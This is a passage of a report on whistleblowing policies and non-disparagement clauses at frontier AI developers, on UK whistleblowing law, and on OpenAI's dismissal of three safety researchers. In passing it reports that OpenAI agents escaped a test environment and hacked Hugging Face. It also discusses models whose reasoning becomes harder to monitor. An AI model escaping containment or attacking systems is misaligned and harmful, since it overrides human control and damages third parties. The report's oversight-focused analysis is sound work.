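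OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute also clarify its conflicting 2024 statements about non-disparagement clauses. The company still has mutual non-disparagement agreements with some current or former employees but has otherwise removed such clauses. Its confidentiality terms exempt reports made internally or to regulators, though they can still restrict what people tell the public.

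### Anthropic

Anthropic pledged in 2024 to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements. The Future of Life Institute knew of no public whistleblower or retaliation case at the company between the institute's summer 2025 index and June 2026. The lack of known cases is a good sign, but it also means the pledge has had little public testing.

Anthropic's channel for risk reports grew out of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to letting staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, of any breach. Readers of a LessWrong post, *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, welcomed the channel. One asked whether employees could also report anonymously to governments, and another suggested letting an outside auditor read the channel's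 rules and publish a verdict. Outsiders could not read the rules themselves until Anthropic published them in December 2025.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how the channel worked at that point. Staff could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside provider. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan's own conduct, so an executive always received them. Board members and, apparently, outside research partners could also use the channel. Anthropic promised to monitor compliance with the rules through internal and external reviews, which AIWI thought no other frontier developer had done.

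AIWI credited Anthropic with publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. No scandal pushed Anthropic to publish, but regulation probably added some pressure, because a California law requiring an anonymous internal channel was due to take effect within weeks.

In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) posted a revised version with more ways to report. Employees can now ask informally whether something might be a breach before deciding whether to report it. This should help people who have seen something odd but don't want to accuse a colleague.

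The policy's main weakness is its scope. It covers breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), while unpublished policies deal with other misconduct. Anthropic can therefore change what counts as a breach by rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a "voluntary framework". The company issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

These revisions can change what employees are able to report. The framework previously committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. An employee who finds that a new model's protections fall short of those recommendations might have had a breach to report under the old framework, but now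 the company may have broken no commitment. OpenAI's category of AI safety concerns avoids this problem because it covers any good-faith worry about harm.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Google's code of conduct covers employees and contractors, names people staff can take concerns to, and forbids retaliation. Google described its internal rules more fully in the institute's survey, but outsiders cannot read the rules themselves.

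Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which it gives to those it covers but does not publish. It told the institute that it was also developing a procedure for AI risks. Staff would be able to report, anonymously if they wished, a breach of Meta's safety framework or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. All of them work at Meta, and at least one would probably have helped make the decision being reported.

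Meta has also continued to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's defence is that she signed the agreement voluntarily, according to an earlier index from the Future of Life Institute. Her lawyer has since said that he cannot promote the book either. The case is not about frontier AI, but an AI researcher who had signed a similar agreement with Meta would have good reason to take it seriously.

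Elon Musk's company xAI has not published a policy. It has said that employees are protected if they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", which would leave out dangers that might take years to develop. In late 2025 xAI gave the institute some details of its internal rules, including promises of confidentiality and no retaliation. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

The French developer Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy but has not published it. It also describes an anonymous channel for users to report problems or suspected fraud, but it is unclear whether staff can use it to report risks from a model.

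Microsoft is harder to compare with the other companies because neither AIWI nor the Future of Life Institute rates it. The institute does name Microsoft among large companies that are highly transparent about their internal reporting systems and publish annual statistics on them. Those statistics could show how often staff use the system, but not what Microsoft promises someone who warns about a frontier model.

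### AIWI's campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, backed by more than 35 signatories, including legal scholars and former AI company employees. The campaign's page, *AI Companies*, rates six developers by how much they disclose. A company at Level 0 has disclosed only that it has a policy. To reach Level 1, it must publish the policy, with details such as who can report, how investigations work and whether staff can appeal. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and what later happened to the people who made them.

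No company has reached Level 2. The page lists only OpenAI at Level 1, although AIWI's December 2025 article counted Anthropic as the second company to publish a policy. The page may be out of date, or AIWI may consider a policy limited to one framework insufficient. OpenAI is rated Level 1 even though its policy has no appeal process, so AIWI evidently does not require every detail it lists.

These levels measure openness, so a company can score well by publishing a bad policy. AIWI argues that publication is still the necessary first step, because it lets prospective employees compare companies and policymakers find gaps in coverage. It also doubts that companies lose anything by publishing, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. The Information reported that an unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

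A good policy also achieves little if staff do not know about it or trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former staff at frontier developers and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One person expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report. AIWI does not publish enough about these interviews to show how common such fears are, but companies could survey their own staff anonymously and publish the results.

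### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute tries to judge the quality of the rules as well as their openness. In its July 2026 index, it scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features of a good whistleblowing system. It took most of these features from an international standard, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added several specific to AI. It based the scores on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

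| Company | Channels and coverage | Protection | Investigation | Oversight of the system | AI-specific rules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.5, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

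The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides for it on the Integrity Line. Full marks on that feature would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. OpenAI may have described such a channel in the survey.

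Google DeepMind's score calls for more caution because it depends heavily on company answers that outsiders cannot check against a published policy. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. It gave Google full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, even though Google DeepMind's UK contracts contain a lifetime ban on criticism. It also gave zero wherever it had no information, so a company with decent private rules could score as badly as one with none.

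The low scores for oversight are more informative. No company received any credit for measuring whether its system works, submitting it to an independent audit or keeping a secure record of how it handled cases. Meta earned the only points in this category, for training its staff. No company received credit for monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. OpenAI's optional check after 30 to 45 days would miss a retaliatory performance review six months later.

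A panel of seven outside experts also graded each company from A to F on governance and accountability. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus and Meta a D-plus, while xAI and Mistral failed. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing. The fourth is the company's legal structure, and each expert could decide how much weight to give it. The experts also considered how companies had treated critics, which counted against Meta. The institute's summary describes Meta's written rules as reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of the non-disparagement agreement.

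### The promises against the 2024 letter

The letter asked companies not to use contracts to restrict criticism, to provide an anonymous process for raising concerns, to support open criticism, and to protect people who go public after other routes fail. In the table, "unverified" means public evidence does not settle the point.

| Company | No contract against criticism | Anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent body | Open criticism | Protection for going public as a last resort |
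|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly: some mutual agreements remain | Partly: Compliance decides what reaches the board; staff must contact regulators themselves | Internal debate only; leaks are misconduct | Only in the EU, where the law provides it |
| Anthropic | Yes for standard severance agreements; other contracts unverified | Partly: covers breaches of one framework and goes first to an executive | Unverified | None found |
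| Google DeepMind | No: lifetime ban in UK contracts | Unverified | Unverified | Claimed in a survey; unverified |
| Meta | No: enforces a non-disparagement agreement | Partly: AI procedure still in development in June 2026 | No: record of suppressing dissent | None found |
| xAI | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | None found |
| Mistral | Unverified | Claims an anonymous channel for users; staff access unverified | Unverified | None found |
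| Microsoft | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |

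## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Some Google DeepMind staff in the United Kingdom have contracts with a non-disparagement clause that forbids them to criticise Google, both while they work there and for the rest of their lives. Google has not said how many people have signed such a contract, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed a confidentiality agreement containing the clause in 2024, the same year OpenAI withdrew similar terms. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. In September 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. On Kirsch's reading, a former employee who agreed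 with Hassabis would break the agreement by adding that Google was moving too fast.

### How the clause became public

Kirsch says that he first objected internally through a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had used AI to make electricity grids more efficient, left for similar reasons. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*. Google had agreed earlier in the year to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings for "any lawful government purpose".

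Both researchers made the clause public on 21 October. Liguori told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life", but still criticised the company. Kirsch posted the text of the clause on X.

Neither of them had resigned over the clause. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, reports that Liguori said the danger lay in "a specific human choice" to put AI into military systems without firm limits. She was less worried about an AI system escaping human control. But the clause covers criticism on any subject, so it also affected colleagues with different concerns about AI.

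After Liguori's interview, current UK staff checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause and others posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Fearing action by the company, two employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. One said the public "deserves to know" about the technology's possible harms and often learns of them only from staff, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

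These accounts come from a few people and do not show how many staff are afraid to speak. The internal discussion suggests that dozens felt able to raise the matter in front of colleagues. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Liguori describing a more fearful workplace: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak."

### Google's two steps

On Friday 30 October a Google executive replied to the internal discussion, saying the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, including by "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses".

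| | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing contract with the clause | The ban applies | The ban is still in the contract, but Google says it will not enforce it |
| New contract | Google has announced no change to the ban | Google has removed the ban |

The executive's statement does not help current employees who want to criticise Google without resigning, although they know the most about its latest models. Because the new terms do not change contracts already signed, staff asked Google to remove the clause from those too. In the statement, the spokesperson did not say whether Google would do so.

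Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, credits Liguori's resignation with a "U-turn" on silencing former staff. Liguori probably deserves credit for the executive's statement, which responded to a discussion her interview had started. The evidence is weaker for the new contracts, because Google did not say when it changed them and might have done so before she spoke, perhaps in response to Kirsch's complaint. "U-turn" also overstates the change, because the ban remains in the old contracts.

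There is no known report that Google has amended those contracts since. On 9 November, Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) described employees as still fighting the clause.

### What UK law protects

Unlike the United States, Great Britain has a general whistleblowing law that covers private companies in every industry. The rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects former workers as well as current ones.

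A disclosure must first pass a test of content. The worker has to disclose information, and she must reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a type of failure listed in the Act. The list includes:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- a deliberate attempt to conceal any of these

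The failure can be past, ongoing or likely, and it can take place in any country. An AI researcher does not always need to allege that her employer broke the law, because a likely danger to people's health or safety is enough. This makes the Act broader than most of the American statutes. However, a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act, which is an important exception for staff who work on military projects.

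The worker must then choose a recipient whom the Act allows. The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer.

| Who receives the information | What else the Act requires |
|---|---|
| The employer | Nothing more |
| A lawyer, in the course of giving her legal advice | Nothing more |
| A body that the government has prescribed for the subject | She reasonably believes that the subject is within the body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
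| Anyone else, including a newspaper | She reasonably believes the information is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, meets one of the three conditions below, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | The same, but without the three conditions |

A worker can meet any one of three conditions for a wider disclosure:

- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed body.
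- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to either of them.
- No prescribed body covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence if she reported internally.

A tribunal deciding whether she acted reasonably considers whom she told, how serious the failure was, whether it was likely to continue, what the employer had done about any earlier report, and whether she followed the company's own reporting procedure. She can go to the press under the Act, but she cannot be sure beforehand that a tribunal will find her choice reasonable.

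The list of prescribed bodies also fits AI poorly, because Britain has no general AI regulator. The Information Commissioner takes reports about personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive takes reports about dangers to the public from work activities. Members of Parliament can take reports on any subject that another listed body covers. A researcher worried about a model's ability to help someone make a weapon might have to guess which of them covers that risk.

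Section 43J of the Act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer "in so far as" it purports to prevent a protected disclosure. The worker does not need an exception written into her contract, so the omission that Kirsch complained about does not remove her right. The clause can otherwise remain in force.

A worker enforces her rights herself. If Google sued her for breaking the clause, she could cite section 43J in her defence. If it punished her for a protected disclosure, she could bring a claim in an employment tribunal. For a dismissal, the disclosure must have been the main reason, while for lesser harm it need only have had more than a trivial influence on the employer. The Act does not task a regulator with finding overbroad clauses and ordering companies to delete them.

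### Two statements by the same researcher

Suppose a researcher in London leaves an AI company whose contract contains a clause like Google's. She makes two statements to a newspaper.

Her first statement is, "In August our tests found that the new model gives users working instructions for making a nerve agent. I told my manager, but the company released it unchanged in September." This gives specific facts that tend to show a danger to people's lives. She has already reported the same information internally. If she reasonably believes it is substantially true, is not being paid for the story and acts reasonably in going to the press, her statement is a protected disclosure. Section 43J then prevents the company from using the clause against her.

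Her second statement is, "The company is building AI too quickly, and I don't trust its leaders to control it." This criticism conveys an opinion but no information about a particular failure. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific factual content to be capable of showing one of the listed failures. Her statement would probably not qualify, regardless of whom she told, so she could not rely on section 43J and would need another argument against the clause.

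The law may therefore protect her when she reveals a confidential test result, but not when she offers an opinion that reveals nothing. This makes sense for a statute meant to expose wrongdoing. But the public debate about AI risk is largely about whether companies are moving too fast and whether their leaders deserve trust, so the contract still governs much of what she could say in it.

Many real statements are harder to classify. Liguori's remark that Google's military work made her "ashamed to work at Google" is criticism. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI. That is closer to information, but he would still have to connect it to a likely crime, legal breach or danger.

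An AI engineer's separate claim against Google may test where the boundary lies. He says the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for the Israeli government, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. He argues that he acted as a whistleblower when he emailed and leafleted colleagues. In his flyers, he alleged that Google provided military AI to "forces committing genocide" and asked, "Is your paycheck worth this?" The allegation might count as information about a crime if he gave enough detail, but the question would not. Google DeepMind disputes his account.

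### Why an unenforced clause still matters

Google could fairly argue that it has solved most of the practical problem. It has told staff that it will not pursue people who leave, and new hires will no longer sign a lifetime ban. In statements in NDTV and Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety, provides dedicated channels for concerns and prohibits retaliation. Under UK law, a report through those channels can be a protected disclosure.

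Google can also reasonably expect some loyalty from its employees. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that employees who criticise their employer are not automatically impartial. They may misjudge a risk, lack context or oppose a lawful business decision. Readers may still give their opinions extra weight because they are insiders.

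These arguments could justify limits on what employees say while Google pays them, but they are much weaker support for a lifetime ban. Former staff still owe Google a duty of confidentiality, so it does not need the ban to protect its secrets. It can also sue for defamation if someone publishes a false claim that causes it serious financial loss. The ban mainly gives Google the additional power to restrict honest opinions and true statements that reveal no secrets, a power it has given up for new hires once they leave.

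An announcement that Google will not enforce the clause is also weaker than an amended contract. If Google sued a former employee for criticising it, she could argue that the lawsuit was unfair because she had relied on the executive's statement. English courts sometimes hold a party to a promise on that ground, but she would have to show that the promise was clear and covered her, and Google has not published the executive's exact words. Future managers might also take a different view of the promise. If Google deleted the clause in a signed amendment, she would only need to produce the document.

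The clause can discourage people even if a court would refuse to enforce it. No court has tested it, according to Главком's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*. To rely on section 43J, an employee must judge whether her statement contains enough information, whether it concerns a listed failure and whether she has chosen a permitted recipient. If she misjudges any of these, the contract may still apply, so it is safer for her to say nothing. One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The employee could not know Google's motive, and the company may have reused old contract wording, but the clause would deter a cautious person either way.

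The UK government plans to restrict non-disparagement clauses and NDAs that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how their employer responded, according to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026). Under the proposed rules, a DeepMind researcher could criticise Google's handling of a harassment complaint despite her non-disparagement clause, but the rules would not protect her if she said its latest model was unsafe.

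## Employees who spoke out in 2026 and the dismissals at OpenAI

In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public call for slower development, and there is no known report of a company punishing anyone for signing. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around 1 October was a harder test of whether staff can speak freely. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said this was a pretext and that they had lost their jobs for putting safety first. OpenAI has not released the evidence that could show which account is right.

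### Criticism of the industry's pace

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, called for an international effort to slow the most advanced AI development so that safety research could catch up. Over a thousand staff at top AI companies signed it, according to the NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, published by KJZZ. Earlier that month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked the software company Hugging Face.

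In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. He said he did not want to be part of a race to build self-improving AI, which he warned could spiral out of control and threaten humanity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. There is no known report that Anthropic took action against him. Others gave video testimonies to Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

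The letter's signatories risked more than Coxon in one respect, because they still had jobs to lose. But a general warning about pace doesn't reveal trade secrets, and a company would struggle to dismiss hundreds of signatories at once. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the idea of pacing soon after Coxon resigned, so staff who supported it were no longer contradicting their bosses. Subtler reprisals, such as a missed promotion, might never become public.

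Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, signed the letter while she worked there. She also coined the term "pacing", according to a letter the three wrote after their dismissal. Nothing public connects her dismissal to her signature.

### How the three came to work with outsiders

Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak worked on safety and on alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions. All three wanted to preserve researchers' ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI staff used chains of thought to find out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company could instead build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which might make them more capable but harder to monitor.

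Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on this subject before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was one of their co-authors. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

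Balesni says that he discussed this proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

As part of his job, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that the company had agreed to let investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's team spent six days in OpenAI's offices, and METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack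 and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Korbak therefore had permission for at least some contact with Greenblatt, and so did Balesni, if his account is accurate. The dispute is about whether they exceeded that permission.

### From a leaked story to three dismissals

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, uses a technique that makes it more powerful but reveals less of its thinking |
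| Later in September | OpenAI announces a leak investigation to staff and questions the three researchers, among others |
| Around 1 October | OpenAI dismisses the three, and The Wall Street Journal reports it |
| 8 October | The researchers publish a letter to OpenAI's leadership |
| 9 October | OpenAI's research leaders publish a reply |
| Later in October | The Wall Street Journal describes the leak investigation |
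| 29 October | Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives ask OpenAI for an explanation |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors; California sues it over the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, although that may only be the day the news broke.

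All three deny ever sharing confidential OpenAI information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's story "confused", but the company still treated it as a possible leak. Those positions are compatible, since a confused article can still contain confidential information.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

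In its first statement, OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", Common Dreams reported. The company did not say what the information was or who had received it. The researchers say they never got a written explanation and that each of them heard a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
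|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

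OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders said in the note of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They added that OpenAI was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

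A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself. This is hard to reconcile with what Wang says she heard when she lost her job. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with an email after opening it, but Wang says she did not share the contents.

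### The researchers' letter

The three addressed their letter to board members and OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They worried that these norms were now changing without anyone telling staff, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

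The letter asked OpenAI to keep its public promise to embed outside safety assessors, to make sure people could still monitor its most advanced models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. It did not ask for reinstatement. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations. Wang replied on X, "Let's see how that pans out."

In a separate post, Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote in another post that the three researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

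Korbak also said former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. He is a party to the dispute and was passing on what others had told him, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. But the dismissals could frighten staff even if OpenAI had a good reason for them, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same.

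### Was the stated reason a pretext?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the explanations looked like pretexts. He found them weak and thought it suspicious that they differed from person to person when OpenAI had dismissed all three at the same hour. This is a fair ground for suspicion, but the pattern could also be innocent, because one leak investigation can uncover different breaches by different people, and simultaneous meetings prevent the first person dismissed from warning the others.

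The order of events gives OpenAI some support. A news story appeared to reveal a closely guarded design, the company looked for the source, and the dismissals followed. But the story was about exactly the kind of design the researchers had been arguing against. If managers already wanted to dismiss the researchers, the leak gave them an opportunity.

OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake, which would be unfair to the researchers but would not be a pretext. People who know about a secret design and oppose it are obvious suspects when it leaks, so the researchers' campaign could have drawn the investigators' attention without anyone wanting to punish them for it. Balesni himself said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

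Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations because they know only what each side has chosen to say. Three kinds of evidence would help.

**The investigation file** should show what OpenAI thinks each researcher disclosed, to whom, and who decided to dismiss them. A message that gave Greenblatt a confidential design would strongly support the company. Its case would be much weaker if investigators had found only that some messages were gone and assumed they contained a leak. The deleted messages are a problem for both sides, since they might have proved a leak or cleared the researchers. The file should also include what managers wrote to each other. If they complained about Korbak's demands for METR's access while discussing whether to dismiss him, that would support his account.

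OpenAI questioned other people in the same investigation. If some of them had also used Signal to talk to outsiders but had not campaigned on safety, and they kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated them differently. OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar conduct.

The known cases do not settle this. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The dismissals suggest that OpenAI was already strict about leaks, so its treatment of the three employees looks less unusual. But Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and Izmailov had recently left it, so their dismissals are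 weak evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who have not worked on safety.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She is another employee who lost her job after disagreeing with the company about safety, but her case did not involve a leak, so it can't usefully be compared with those that did.

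The public knows when OpenAI dismissed the researchers, but not when managers first considered doing so. If managers had discussed the dismissals in August, before The Information's story appeared, the leak investigation would look like an excuse. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if nobody had suggested dismissing the researchers until investigators examined the phones.

### OpenAI as judge in its own case

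OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated whether the researchers had broken them, and decided that its response was not retaliation. Its Raising Concerns Policy should have protected Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring, but the policy does not cover messages to outside safety organisations, so whether he could contact Greenblatt depended on what OpenAI had permitted.

Apparently nobody had spelled out the limits of that permission. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. Without such rules, a company can encourage these contacts while they are useful and later treat some of them as misconduct. An accused employee would have trouble defending herself, because she could point only to what colleagues normally did.

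OpenAI's policy also offers no clear way to challenge the result. The researchers could write to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI has not announced that the committee, or anyone outside the company, reviewed the dismissals. The company's own research leaders gave the public assurance that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying its designs. Anthropic also excludes model architectures from the information its employees should share with METR, even though it has promised METR's staff "employee-like access". OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which can protect former employees as well as the company.

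However, privacy is a poor reason for withholding an explanation from the researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. The company may have feared that a written answer would be used against it in court. It could still let an independent lawyer or a retired judge read the investigation file in confidence and publish whether the evidence supports the stated reasons. That would not require OpenAI to reveal anything about its models.

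### Who has asked for the evidence

As soon as the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, promised to demand answers from OpenAI. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

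The members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI requested answers by 13 November, but no reply is publicly known. A letter from individual members does not oblige a company to answer. A committee would have to issue a subpoena to compel an answer.

The lawmakers also cited a September New York Times report about warnings inside OpenAI. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees reportedly told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could launch on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

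There is no known report that OpenAI punished the two employees. If the account is accurate, they raised their warning internally, as companies want staff to do, and executives disregarded it. A promise not to retaliate would not have helped them, because it does not oblige anyone to act on a concern.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The suit does not include a retaliation claim on behalf of the three researchers, but it could still bring out evidence about how OpenAI treated internal warnings, since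 Bonta blames the attack on a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

Even a subpoena may not produce documents quickly. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

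METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It has since hired Greenblatt, and both METR and Redwood Research say they take confidentiality seriously. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not stopped so far. On 16 November, it signed assessment agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

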